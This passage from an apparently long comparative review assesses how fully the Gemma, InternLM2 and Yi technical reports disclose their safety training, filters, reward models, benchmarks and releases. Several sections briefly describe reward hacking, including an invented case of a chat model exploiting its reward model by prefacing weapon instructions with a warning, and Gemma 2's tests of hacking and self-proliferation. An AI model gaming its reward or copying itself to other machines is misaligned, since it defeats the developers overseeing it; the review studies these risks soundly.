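Google used preference data from human raters to train a reward model under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical model behind the standard pairwise loss. The report doesn't give the number of pairs, the raters' guidelines, the reward model's size or how Google weighed safety against helpfulness. Google then trained the chat model with "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" that it did not name. It used a large model as an automatic rater to tune the settings, which the report doesn't give, and to limit reward hacking, in which a model learns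 to score well without giving better responses.

| Step | Quantity | Source | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | Size of the training text, but not the amount removed | Web documents, mathematics and code | Rules and classifiers, without names or thresholds |
| SFT data | None | People and unnamed language models | None |
| Preference data | None | Human raters | None |
| Reward model | None | The preference data | The type of loss |
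| Reinforcement learning | None | "High-quality" prompts of unstated origin | None, and the algorithm is unnamed |

### Safety tests of the first models

Google compared its chat models on public benchmarks with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The revised report gives results for an updated version, Gemma 1.1, in the main text and for the original models in an appendix.

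| Benchmark | What it tests | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicity | Toxic continuations of web text | 8.44 | 6.86 | 7.90 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text about minority groups | 61.77 | 29.77 | 39.59 |
| BOLD | Bias in open-ended text | 46.0 | 45.57 | 49.08 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Preference for stereotyped sentences | 32.76 | 45.82 | 51.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Stereotyped guesses when the text gives no answer | 97.53 | 62.58 | 92.54 |
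| BBQ, disambiguated | Accuracy when the text does give an answer | 84.45 | 54.62 | 71.99 |
| Winogender | Gender bias in reading pronouns | 64.3 | 51.25 | 54.17 |
| WinoBias 1_2 | Gender bias about occupations | 65.72 | 56.12 | 59.09 |
| WinoBias 2_2 | The same, with easier sentences | 84.53 | 91.1 | 92.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 48.54 | 31.81 | 44.84 |

Lower scores are better on the two toxicity tests, and higher scores are better on the last six rows. Gemma 7B beats Mistral on three of these eight tests and loses on five. BOLD and CrowS-Pairs are harder to interpret because Mesnard and colleagues do not explain how they scored them. They claim that Gemma outperforms competitors on six standard safety benchmarks, but they don't say which six.

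Like ToxiGen, the other benchmarks don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Outsiders can run all of them on the downloaded models, but the report leaves out some of the settings, and one that it includes conflicts with Google's next report. It lists the ambiguous BBQ questions as "1-shot", meaning that the prompt included one worked example. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) lists the same scores for Gemma 1.1 as "4-shot". One of the labels must be wrong, so someone whose rerun gave a different score would not know whether using the wrong number of examples had caused the difference.

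Scores from different developers may not be comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name. Meta reported 0.01% on ToxiGen for its largest Llama 2 chat model, while Gemma 7B scored 39.59. Such a large gap probably reflects a different scoring method more than a difference in safety. Google did not run Llama 2 itself, citing the model's restrictive licence.

Google also had people compare responses from Gemma and Mistral on about 400 prompts that tested basic safety. With ties counted as half a win, Gemma 7B won 58% of the comparisons and Gemma 2B won 56.5%. Raters preferred Gemma 7B's response 42.9% of the time and Mistral's 26.9%, and called the rest ties. Gemma 1.1 did better, with 63.5% for the 7B model and 60.1% for the 2B, but the revised report does not explain what Google changed in the training.

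The 95% confidence interval for the original 7B result runs from 55.9% to 60.1%. With a single judgment on each of 400 prompts, it would be about twice as wide, so Google may have collected several judgments per prompt. The report doesn't give the number of raters per prompt or their instructions.

A win rate also doesn't show how often either model did something harmful. Gemma could win 58% of the time if both models were nearly always safe, or if both were often unsafe and Gemma slightly less so. Llama 2's human evaluation at least measured violations directly. Outsiders can't recheck Google's result because the prompts are private, though keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the test by accident.

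### Documents for deployment

Google published other safety documents in addition to the report. A model card summarises the model for potential users. The terms of use include a prohibited use policy, although Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that Google cannot stop someone from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes. Google also published a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, and later added to it a tool for comparing two models' responses, a method for training custom classifiers on a few examples, and a tool for debugging prompts.

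These materials help people who want to deploy a model. A company building a homework helper for children, for example, needs to know which uses the terms forbid, what kinds of harm Google tested for, and how to screen messages before they reach the model. It doesn't need to know how many safety examples Google used, but a researcher trying to reproduce the safety training does.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends a related distinction between how easily outsiders can audit a model and how safely it behaves.

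### ShieldGemma

In July 2024, Google released ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers that check users' messages and a model's responses, much like Llama Guard and the guard classifiers that Alibaba later built for Qwen. ShieldGemma comes in three sizes based on Gemma 2. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes training much more specifically than the report on Gemma itself.

Google had a language model generate harmful topics, subtopics and settings, such as an email or a report, and then write prompts to match. This produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-response pairs. Google added 20,000 more difficult or more varied examples, and 14,000 from Anthropic's public preference data. It then selected 15,000 of the 134,000 examples for people to label, mostly ones where an earlier Gemma model gave an uncertain prediction of whether the text broke a rule. Three raters labelled each example, and Google used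 the majority label. It used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing.

The paper also defines six types of harm, prints the instructions given to the classifier and lists the training settings, including a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 4,000 steps. The classifier answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text breaks a given rule. In the published tests, Google converted the answer into a score:

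score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to each answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. A developer can choose how high the score must be before a message is blocked.

On two public tests, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma averaged 10.8 points higher than the first Llama Guard on a measure of accuracy across all thresholds. The paper's broader claim that every ShieldGemma model beat every rival is not true on every test. On ToxicChat, for example, the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.708, compared with 0.694 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

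An outsider could follow this recipe fairly closely with new data. Google can evidently describe safety training in detail, at least for a classifier. An outsider could also use ShieldGemma's score as a safety reward in their own RLHF, but the resulting model would learn ShieldGemma's rules, which may differ from the judgments of the people who rated Gemma's responses. Like Llama Guard, ShieldGemma was released too late to count toward the artifacts score.

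In 2025, Google released ShieldGemma 2, which checks images. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card* (2025), its training data combined synthetic images with relevant images from WebLI, a dataset of web images and text.

### What changed in later versions

The Gemma 2 report, by Riviere and colleagues, adds details about training. A larger model wrote most of the SFT responses, and some of the prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The reward model was about ten times the size of the model being trained. The report also lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent, including hate speech, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. It still does not give the number of safety examples or preference pairs.

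The safety results are mixed. On ToxiGen, the smallest Gemma 2 model scored 48.32, worse than the 29.64 of the smallest Gemma 1.1 model. In a human comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o on safety prompts, the three Gemma 2 models won 55% to 57.8% of the time, while Gemma 1.1 7B won 42.8%. This time, Google gave neither the number of prompts nor confidence intervals for the safety results. The wins, ties and losses for the 9-billion-parameter model add up to only 95.7%, and the mistake is probably in the losses because the stated win rate matches the wins and ties.

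Gemma 2's most detailed tests concern dangerous capabilities. The largest model solved 34 of 76 simulated hacking challenges in one public set but none of 13 in a harder one. It also failed all ten tests of self-proliferation, the ability to copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. Such results help developers decide whether to release a model, but developers can learn little from them about safety training, because a model can fail these tests just because it lacks the skill.

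The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the model's reinforcement learning used improved versions of BOND, WARM and WARP, which Google researchers had described in separate papers. BOND trains a model to imitate the best of several responses, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several trained chat models. An outsider could start from those papers, but the report does not explain the improvements or how the reward discouraged harmful responses.

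The same report contains less about testing. Google "prioritised a streamlined set of evaluations", and the main text has neither the table of public safety benchmarks nor a human comparison on safety prompts. It describes the rate of policy violations as low without giving a figure. Google calls such tests assurance evaluations. According to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, a group outside the development team runs them on strictly held-out data. This makes the tests more independent of the developers, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

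Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict how people use the model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), published in July, states that Google tested the models without safety filters and that unjustified refusals remained low. Both are useful additions, but the report again gives no safety figures. It says that training after pretraining followed an approach similar to Gemma 3's, but does not describe the reinforcement learning. The list of policy areas no longer includes personal information or medical advice, though Google may not have changed the underlying policies.

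| Detail | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pretraining text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| List of harmful content to prevent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Type of loss | Relative size | Averaging method | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning methods named | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scores on public safety benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Not in main text | No |
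| Human comparison on safety prompts | Yes, with sample size | Yes, without sample size | Not in main text | No |
| Policy violation rate | No | In words only | In words only | In words only |

Google's separate *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4, which follows a European Union template, adds little. It discloses that Google used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data, but on safety it mentions only that filtering "may" remove pornographic, violent or illegal content. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin gave the summary 59.54% for transparency and 53.6% for usefulness, mainly because Google gave general answers where the template asked for specifics. NVIDIA, which hosts the largest Gemma 4 model, lists the labelling method for the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

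Google has written more about safety for its proprietary models than for Gemma. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has an eight-part section on safety, with separate parts on training, automated red teaming and tests by outsiders. Google applies the same safety evaluations to Gemma 4 as to Gemini, but that doesn't show that the training was the same.

### Scores for the first Gemma report

The first Gemma report scores 6 out of 15, four points below Llama 2. It matches Llama 2 on released artifacts and evaluation protocol but scores lower on safety data, reward model design and ablations. Later versions would not clearly do better overall, because Google added details about training but removed details about testing.

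| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 1 | Google mentions filters, synthetic and human examples and human raters, but gives no amounts and no source for the safety prompts |
| Reward model design | 1 | The report names a standard type of loss, but not the starting model, the size or the role of safety in the reward |
| Released artifacts | 1 | Outsiders can download finished weights, but nothing from the safety stages |
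| Safety ablations | 1 | Google chose its data and settings partly by comparing models on safety, but published none of those results |
| Evaluation protocol | 2 | The benchmarks are public and the human comparison has a sample size and confidence intervals, but the safety prompts, rater instructions and some settings are missing |

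## InternLM2: content filters, one conditional reward model and staged checkpoints

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao et al., 2024) in March 2024, the same month as Google's first report on Gemma. It describes open-weight models with 1.8 billion, 7 billion and 20 billion parameters. It lists its guidance on preparing data among its main contributions, and an outsider could follow much of that guidance. The report covers the content filter and the reward model at length but contains no safety test of the chat models.

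### Filtering the pretraining text

The lab collected web pages, books, papers and patents. Web pages made up 86% of the text by size. The lab first removed badly formatted documents and near-duplicates, then applied four safety filters:

1. It blocked about 13 million web domains that it considered unsafe.
2. It searched the text for 36,289 unsafe words. It compiled this list cautiously because word blocking can remove a lot of harmless text. For example, a list with too many names for body parts would also catch medical advice.
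3. It ran a toxicity classifier. To build it, the lab fine-tuned BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, on a public dataset from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions.
4. It ran a pornography classifier, also a fine-tuned BERT model. For the training data, the lab took a sample of its own deduplicated text and labelled it with the Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity and similar traits.

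*WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about the filters. It describes an English web dataset that the same lab built with the same four filters and lists of the same length. To train the toxicity classifier, the lab merged Kaggle's six labels, such as "threat" and "insult", into a single yes-or-no label. For the pornography classifier, it drew 100,000 documents from domains on a public list of pornographic sites and the same number from elsewhere, labelled them with an API and kept 60,000.

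| Filter | Details in the InternLM2 report | Added by the WanJuan-CC paper | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list | Approximate length | Nothing | The domains and the reasons for including them |
| Word list | Exact length | Nothing | The words, and how many matches remove a document |
| Toxicity classifier | Type of model and public training data | How to merge the labels | Training settings and threshold |
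| Pornography classifier | Type of model and source of the labels | Source and size of the sample | The sample itself, training settings and threshold |

An outsider could train a similar toxicity classifier in an afternoon, and a similar pornography classifier with a little more work. The lab's blocklists are harder to replace because an outsider could not tell how much public blocklists overlap with them.

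The report is also unclear about how the thresholds worked. According to Cai and colleagues, the lab removed documents that scored below the threshold, which makes sense only if a high score means that a document is safe. The classifiers may have worked that way, or the sentence may be a mistake.

The report also does not explain how the lab screened Chinese text for toxicity. Chinese web pages made up 19% of the text, but the comments in the Kaggle dataset are in English.

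Jin and colleagues report that the four filters together removed 14.3% of the English documents left after deduplication. They do not report how much each filter removed or how accurate either classifier was.

To test the result, Jin and colleagues drew 100,000 documents at random from WanJuan-CC and from each of two other public web datasets, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They scored every document on seven traits with the Perspective API. For each trait, they calculated the percentage of documents above each threshold and took the area under the curve. This area is roughly 100 times the average score, so lower is better. WanJuan-CC had the lowest figure on all seven traits. Its figure for toxicity was 3.45, compared with 4.02 for RedPajama and 4.48 for RefinedWeb, and its figure for sexually explicit text was 1.28, compared with 2.19 and 2.42.

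These figures are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the safety filters. After applying those filters, the lab also removed advertisements and badly written text, which cut the remaining data by about half and may have lowered the scores too. The result for sexual content is also not fully independent, because the InternLM2 report identifies Perspective as the source of the pornography classifier's labels, so data filtered by that classifier should score well on Perspective.

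The lab released 100 billion tokens of WanJuan-CC, about a tenth of the dataset. Anyone can inspect this text to see what passed the filters. Working out what failed is much harder, even though the original web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive, because a page missing from the release may have failed a safety filter or a quality filter, or the lab may have left it out of the public tenth.

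### Supervised fine-tuning

The lab used 10 million examples for SFT, compared with 27,540 for Llama 2. It screened them for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Cai and colleagues don't describe how. They list general conversation, language tasks, mathematics, code and function calls among the topics but don't say how many examples contain harmful prompts or refusals.

Even a rough figure for the share of safety examples would help, because the dataset has 10 million examples. An outsider would need to write 10,000 safety examples if the share were 0.1%, or 500,000 if it were 5%. The training settings are clearer. The lab trained the 7-billion- and 20-billion-parameter models for one pass over the data, with a starting learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵.

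### One reward model with several system prompts

Cai and colleagues argue that using separate reward models for conflicting aims, as Llama 2 does, makes training slower and more expensive. They instead trained a single conditional reward model that takes a different system prompt for each kind of preference.

During reinforcement learning, the chat model first responds to a query. The lab then adds a system prompt suited to the query's domain before the query and response, and the reward model scores the whole text. This prompt is not part of the chat model's input.

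Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and the chat model writes a full lesson. The reward model might score the lesson 3 under a system prompt about helpfulness and −2 under one about harmlessness. (These prompts and scores are invented.) The system prompt therefore serves the same purpose as Llama 2's rule for combining two scores.

The report does not print any of these system prompts or state how many there were. It also does not explain how the lab sorted queries into domains, so an outsider would not know whether the question about locks should get the helpfulness or the harmlessness prompt. Llama 2's prompt tags leave a similar gap, but Meta's threshold for very low safety scores gave untagged prompts some protection. The InternLM2 report describes no such backup. If the lab put a harmful query in the wrong domain, the reward model would presumably have judged the response by the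 wrong standard.

The InternLM2 report documents the rest of the design well. The lab built each reward model from the SFT model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. Each reward model had the same number of parameters as the chat model it would train. The lab trained each reward model for one pass over up to 2.4 million preference pairs, in batches of 16,384 tokens, while lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶.

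Those pairs covered dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output. Cai and colleagues do not state how many concerned harmlessness. In a later model card, InternLM, the lab's team for these models, adds that people labelled some of the pairs and AI systems produced others, and that the data were in English and Chinese, but it doesn't state what share concerned safety either.

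### The focal ranking loss and the score penalty

The lab changed the standard pairwise loss so that easy pairs would count for less. If P stands for σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the standard loss is −log P. The lab's focal ranking loss is

loss = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − 0.5))^γ · log P

with γ set to 2. If the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round, P is below 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the loss is the same as the standard one. If it ranks the pair correctly, the bracket is less than 1 and shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

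For P = 0.6, the bracketed term is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 and its square is 0.64, so the standard loss of 0.51 falls to 0.33. For P = 0.9, the bracketed term is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.004.

| P | Standard loss | Multiplier | Focal ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 1 | 1.204 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.327 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Under the standard loss, the pair at 0.6 has about five times the loss of the pair at 0.9. Under the focal loss, it has about 78 times the loss. A pair's effect on training depends on how steeply its loss falls as the two scores move apart. That slope is 4 times as steep for the pair at 0.6 as for the pair at 0.9 under the standard loss, and 56 times as steep under the focal loss.

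For safety, this probably means that obvious pairs, such as a refusal and a set of bomb-making instructions, soon have almost no further effect because the reward model reliably ranks them correctly. Borderline pairs then dominate, and their labels depend most on the annotators' guidelines, which the lab did not publish. Llama 2's margins have nearly the opposite effect, since they require the largest score gap on the clearest pairs.

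The lab also added a penalty to keep scores between −5 and 5. For a score x, it is

penalty = −(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

and the total loss is the ranking loss plus 0.02 times the penalty. At a score of 0, the penalty adds −0.064 to the loss. At 4 it adds −0.044, which is hardly different, but at 4.99 it adds 0.046, and it grows without limit as the score approaches 5. The same happens near −5. Scores can therefore move fairly freely in the middle of the range but cannot leave it.

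The penalty also stops all the scores from drifting up or down together, which the standard loss allows. Cai and colleagues wanted a stable range so that they would not have to adjust their PPO settings for each new reward model. A stable range also helps outsiders, because the lab's PPO settings are more likely to work for them if their own reward model produces scores in the same range.

### Three rounds of online RLHF

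The lab tried to limit reward hacking by updating the reward model over three rounds of RLHF. It used two methods, which Cai and colleagues call the fast path and the slow path.

The fast path repairs specific weaknesses in the reward model. After a round of PPO, the lab looked for ways the chat model had learned to exploit the reward model. It then built preference pairs that highlighted each exploit, using responses from early and late in the same round. Between 20 and 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop each exploit.

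Suppose the reward model gives high scores to any response that opens with a safety warning. The chat model might then learn to put a warning at the top of instructions for making a weapon. The lab could pair these responses with refusals from earlier in training, label the refusals as better, and train the reward model on the pairs. This example is invented, because the report doesn't describe any of the patterns the lab found.

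The slow path improves the reward model more generally. The lab collected responses from the SFT model and from early and late PPO models, and professional annotators compared them. Because labelling is slow, each round used only the comparisons ready when it began, which might not include any from the newest model.

Over the three rounds, the lab collected thousands of corrective pairs and new comparisons. An outsider could follow the same procedure, but their reward model may have different weaknesses, which they would have to find themselves. Cai and colleagues do not explain how the lab spotted the patterns, or whether any involved harmful responses.

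They give the PPO settings in much more detail.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Queries | About 200,000 |
| Iterations | About 400 |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.01 |
| Learning rate, chat model | 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate, critic | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sampling of responses | Top-p of 0.9 |
| Weight of the pretraining loss | 0.5 |

These figures give about 500 queries per iteration. The critic is an extra model that PPO uses to predict a response's reward. The lab trained the critic alone for 50 iterations before updating the chat model. The pretraining loss comes from ordinary text mixed into PPO, which helps the chat model retain what it has already learned. With β at 0.01, a divergence of 20 from the starting model would lower a response's reward by 0.2, which is small on a scale from −5 to 5.

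An outsider would still need to know what share of the 200,000 queries were harmful. If there were very few, the chat model would have had little training in refusing, no matter how well the reward model scored refusals. The lab also chose the best checkpoints for release using validation sets that the report does not describe, so safety may or may not have affected the choice.

### Tests and ablations

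The report evaluates InternLM2 on about 30 benchmarks, none of which measures whether the chat models refuse harmful requests. Most cover exams, language, reasoning, coding, long documents and tool use. The alignment chapter, where a safety test would fit best, uses five benchmarks. Four rate the quality of answers to ordinary questions, and the fifth, IFEval, checks whether a model follows formatting instructions, such as using only capital letters.

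The appendix contains prompts for evaluating mathematics, data analysis and general helpfulness, but no harmful prompts and no scoring rule for safety. The closest equivalent to a safety system prompt is the phrase "a harmless AI assistant", which describes the model in an example about checking the weather in Shanghai.

The report includes one ablation relevant to safety. The lab trained its 7-billion-parameter reward model with and without the conditional system prompts and measured how often each version picked the preferred response on public datasets.

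| Test data | Without prompts | With prompts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless-base | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| Anthropic Helpful-base | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic Helpful-online | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| OpenAI Summarize | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |

The prompts raised accuracy on all six datasets, but least on harmlessness. Cai and colleagues do not give the number of test pairs or a margin of error. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error on each accuracy figure would be about one percentage point, so a gain of 0.71 points might be due to chance.

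This is a weak result for a method that the lab introduced partly to reconcile helpfulness with harmlessness. But the single model scored reasonably well on both even without the prompts. UltraRM, an open 13-billion-parameter reward model, scored 75.02 on Helpful-base but only 37.02 on Harmless-base, so it usually gave the higher score to the response that annotators had judged more harmful. The lab's model did not have this problem, probably more because of its training pairs than its prompts.

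The ablation also tests only the reward model. The lab did not train a separate chat model with each version of it and compare how often the chat models refused harmful requests. The report's second ablation compares starting the critic from the reward model with starting it from the SFT model. It measures the critic's loss and the overall reward, and does not concern safety.

### Released checkpoints, reward models and code

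The lab released much more of its intermediate work than Meta or Google did for the models in this comparison.

| Stage | Released model |
|---|---|
| General pretraining | InternLM2-Base |
| Further training on science and other selected data | InternLM2 |
| SFT | InternLM2-Chat-SFT |
| RLHF | InternLM2-Chat |
| Reward model training | InternLM2-Reward |

The chat models from before and after RLHF are especially useful because outsiders can give both the same harmful prompts and measure how much RLHF changed the refusal rate, a test Cai and colleagues never ran. It isn't possible for Llama 2 or Gemma because neither has a public SFT checkpoint. However, RLHF trained the model on everything from poetry to mathematics at once, so a change in refusals could have come from any part of that mix.

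Someone who wants to repeat SFT should probably start from InternLM2-Base, the model before its further training on selected data. Cai and colleagues note that most of their SFT results came from this model.

InternLM released its reward models about three months after the report. Its collection page lists three, with 1.8 billion, 7 billion and 20 billion parameters. InternLM (2024) uploaded the largest on 28 June. According to the model card, the lab used the 7-billion-parameter model in InternLM2-Chat's RLHF. The card does not include which of the three rounds that model came from, so outsiders can't be sure that it has all the corrections.

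InternLM tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs in which a reward model must score the better response higher. Accuracy on the safety part was 81.8% for the smallest model, 88.3% for the middle one and 89.4% for the largest. InternLM also published a results file for the 7-billion-parameter model, so an outsider could rerun the benchmark and compare the scores.

However, InternLM left the conditional system prompts out of this test to make the comparison with other reward models fair. The sample code on the model card doesn't include them either. An outsider can therefore download the conditional reward model but has to guess how to switch it to its harmlessness setting. The model still works without the prompts, with a good score of 88.3%, but the lab used it with them in RLHF.

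The code for training the reward model is public in XTuner, the lab's toolkit for fine-tuning language models. XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍* ("Introduction to reward models") says that the toolkit includes InternLM2's loss function and that the lab used it to train the released reward models. XTuner also has guides to preparing preference data and running DPO. A researcher with their own safety preference pairs could therefore train a reward model using the lab's design without writing the loss from the formula.

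XTuner is less helpful for reproducing the PPO stage. Cai and colleagues describe an RLHF framework built on InternEvo, the lab's system for training across many processors. XTuner's later guide to reinforcement learning, *Loss Function*, uses a different algorithm, GRPO, as its main example. An outsider may have to reconstruct the PPO run from the settings in the report.

The lab did not publish the SFT examples or preference pairs with the report. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence. The weights are free for academic research, and companies can apply for a free commercial licence.

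### Later work from the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The lab's later report, *SafeWork-R1* (2025), focuses on safety. It covers a model trained with SafeLadder, a sequence of steps meant to improve safety and general ability together. The sequence starts with SFT on written-out reasoning, followed by several kinds of reinforcement learning. The report also has sections on three verifiers, which check a model's output for safety, values and knowledge, and on ways to intervene while the model is answering.

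The SafeWork-R1 report includes separate evaluations of safety and values, which the InternLM2 report lacks. An appendix describes an experiment on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. This could interest outsiders because a recipe that works on a second model is less likely to depend on peculiarities of the first. But SafeWork-R1 appeared more than a year after InternLM2 and uses a different training sequence, so it does not affect InternLM2's disclosure score.

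The lab's recent general reports focus on science. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model for text and images whose pretraining data included more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. For reinforcement learning, the lab used a framework called Mixture-of-Rewards and a set of training tasks, and claims that they made training ten times cheaper than public baselines. *Intern-S1-Pro* (March 2026) describes a much larger scientific model.

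### Scores for InternLM2

InternLM2 scores 8 out of 15, two points above Gemma and two below Llama 2. The evaluation score is debatable because the lab tested its reward model on harmlessness. That result counts here as an ablation, since a safety evaluation has to examine the chat model's responses, but a more generous scorer might give one point for evaluation.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
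| Safety data | 2 | The filter has four clear steps and a public training set for one classifier, but the lists, thresholds and numbers of safety examples and pairs are missing |
| Reward model design | 2 | The starting model, losses and training settings are all there, but the system prompts that separate harmlessness from helpfulness are not |
| Released artifacts | 2 | Outsiders can download chat models from before and after RLHF, three reward models and the reward training code, but not the preference pairs or system prompts needed to rerun that training |
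| Safety ablations | 2 | One experiment measures how the system prompts affect accuracy on harmlessness, but the prompts are unpublished and the lab did not test the effect on a chat model |
| Evaluation protocol | 0 | The report contains no safety test of the chat models |

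## Yi: a safety taxonomy without data counts or test results

01.AI, a Beijing company founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, released its first Yi models in November 2023 and its report on them in March 2024. *Yi* (Young, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes pretrained and chat models with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters. Its safety chapter, only a few short paragraphs long, introduces RAISE, the Responsible AI Safety Engine. 01.AI says RAISE covers pretraining, alignment and deployment, but the chapter discusses only the first two. The chapters on data, fine-tuning and evaluation contain a few more details about safety.

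### Filters for the pretraining text

01.AI trained the models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. It used blocklists of web addresses, domains and words to filter pages, then ran four trained scorers over the remaining web pages. Three checked for unusual, low-quality or incoherent text. The fourth, the safety scorer, removed toxic pages, such as those containing violence, pornography or political propaganda. Young and colleagues explain that Chinese pages from Common Crawl contain more pornography and gambling than simple rules can catch.

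An outsider could not rebuild the safety scorer from this description, which leaves out the type of model, its training data and its threshold. The "political propaganda" category would be especially hard to reproduce without a definition, because two teams could interpret it very differently. Young and colleagues write that their whole pipeline removes a much higher share of text than earlier ones, but they don't give the share. The InternLM2 report at least gives the sizes of its blocklists.

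The report is also inconsistent about personal information. The data chapter describes anonymizing email addresses and phone numbers, while the safety chapter describes removing text that contains personal identifiers. A reader can't tell whether a page with a phone number was anonymized or removed.

### Fourteen named concerns

For alignment, 01.AI first drew up a taxonomy of safety concerns, based on two earlier papers. One is about improving dialogue agents with targeted human judgments, and the other presents BeaverTails, a preference dataset for safety. The Yi report names 14 concerns:

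- violent behaviour, illegal activities, substance abuse and cybersecurity threats;
- hate speech, discriminatory practices and religious sensitivities;
- self-harm, mental health issues and sexually explicit content;
- privacy breaches, ethical violations, superstition and "environmental disharmony".

The grouping here is only for readability, and the taxonomy may contain other concerns because the report introduces these as examples. The list is still more specific than anything in the first Gemma report. Someone writing new harmful prompts could use it to check for gaps, such as superstition, that they might not have thought of.

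But readers can't tell from the names alone how the model should respond. A flat refusal may suit a request for malware but would be a poor answer to someone who describes thoughts of self-harm. Young and colleagues do not define the concerns, give any safety examples or describe a good response. They write only that they curated datasets to match the taxonomy, mixed them with their SFT dialogues and added prompts that simulate attacks.

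### Rebuilding the fine-tuning run

The SFT settings are much clearer.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dialogues | Fewer than 10,000 |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Steps | 300 |
| Maximum sequence length | 4,096 tokens |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, constant |
| Optimizer | AdamW (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, ε = 10⁻⁸) |
| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |
| NEFTune noise scale | 45 for the 34B model, 5 for the 6B model |

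NEFTune adds random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input during fine-tuning. The loss is ordinary next-word prediction, computed only on the responses.

The run took 300 steps with a batch size of 64, so it covered 19,200 sequences. If each dialogue took up one sequence, 10,000 dialogues would mean 1.92 passes over the data. 01.AI used fewer than 10,000, so the average would be slightly higher. A set of 9,600 dialogues would give two passes, and 6,400 would give three.

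This calculation would be wrong if 01.AI packed several short dialogues into each sequence, as it later did for another model, Yi-Lightning. With three dialogues per sequence, training would go through 9,600 dialogues six times. The Yi report doesn't mention packing.

It is also unclear whether the 10,000 dialogues include the safety datasets. Young and colleagues list safety among the areas covered by their fine-tuning prompts, which suggests that the dialogues include at least some safety examples. In the safety chapter, however, they say that 01.AI mixed its safety datasets with "our dialog SFT data", as if the two were separate. The number of steps fits either reading. The amounts below are invented and assume one example per sequence.

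| Dialogues in the main set | Separate safety examples | Total | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | 0 | 9,600 | 2 |
| 9,600 | 3,200 | 12,800 | 1.5 |
| 9,600 | 9,600 | 19,200 | 1 |

If 01.AI used every example at least once and did not pack them, the total could not exceed 19,200. The main set has close to 10,000 dialogues, so there could then be anywhere from zero to more than 9,000 separate safety examples.

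The report's description of the data mix does not narrow this down. 01.AI chose the mix with an approximate grid search, which tries combinations of preset values and keeps the best. For each ability, it tried proportions of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. These were probably fractions of the examples available for that ability, though the report doesn't specify.

Suppose 01.AI had 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 others. At a proportion of 1, safety examples would make up 10% of the mix and fill 1,920 of the 19,200 sequences, an average of six or seven per batch. At 1/64, only about 16 safety examples would remain, and they would fill about 34 sequences, or roughly one every nine batches. Small safety datasets can work well, so a low share would not necessarily mean weak training.

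Young and colleagues don't report how many safety examples were available or what proportion they chose. They name eight areas of ability, and seven possible proportions for each would allow 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, combinations. 01.AI can have tried only a tiny fraction of these, and the report doesn't list the ones it tried. The company used validation results and in-house human evaluations to guide the search, but the report doesn't specify whether these measured harmlessness.

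An outsider could fine-tune the pretrained model with different shares of safety data until it refused as often as Yi's chat model. This might produce a similar model, but it would not reveal what share 01.AI used, because a small set of firm refusals could raise the refusal rate as much as a larger set of careful answers.

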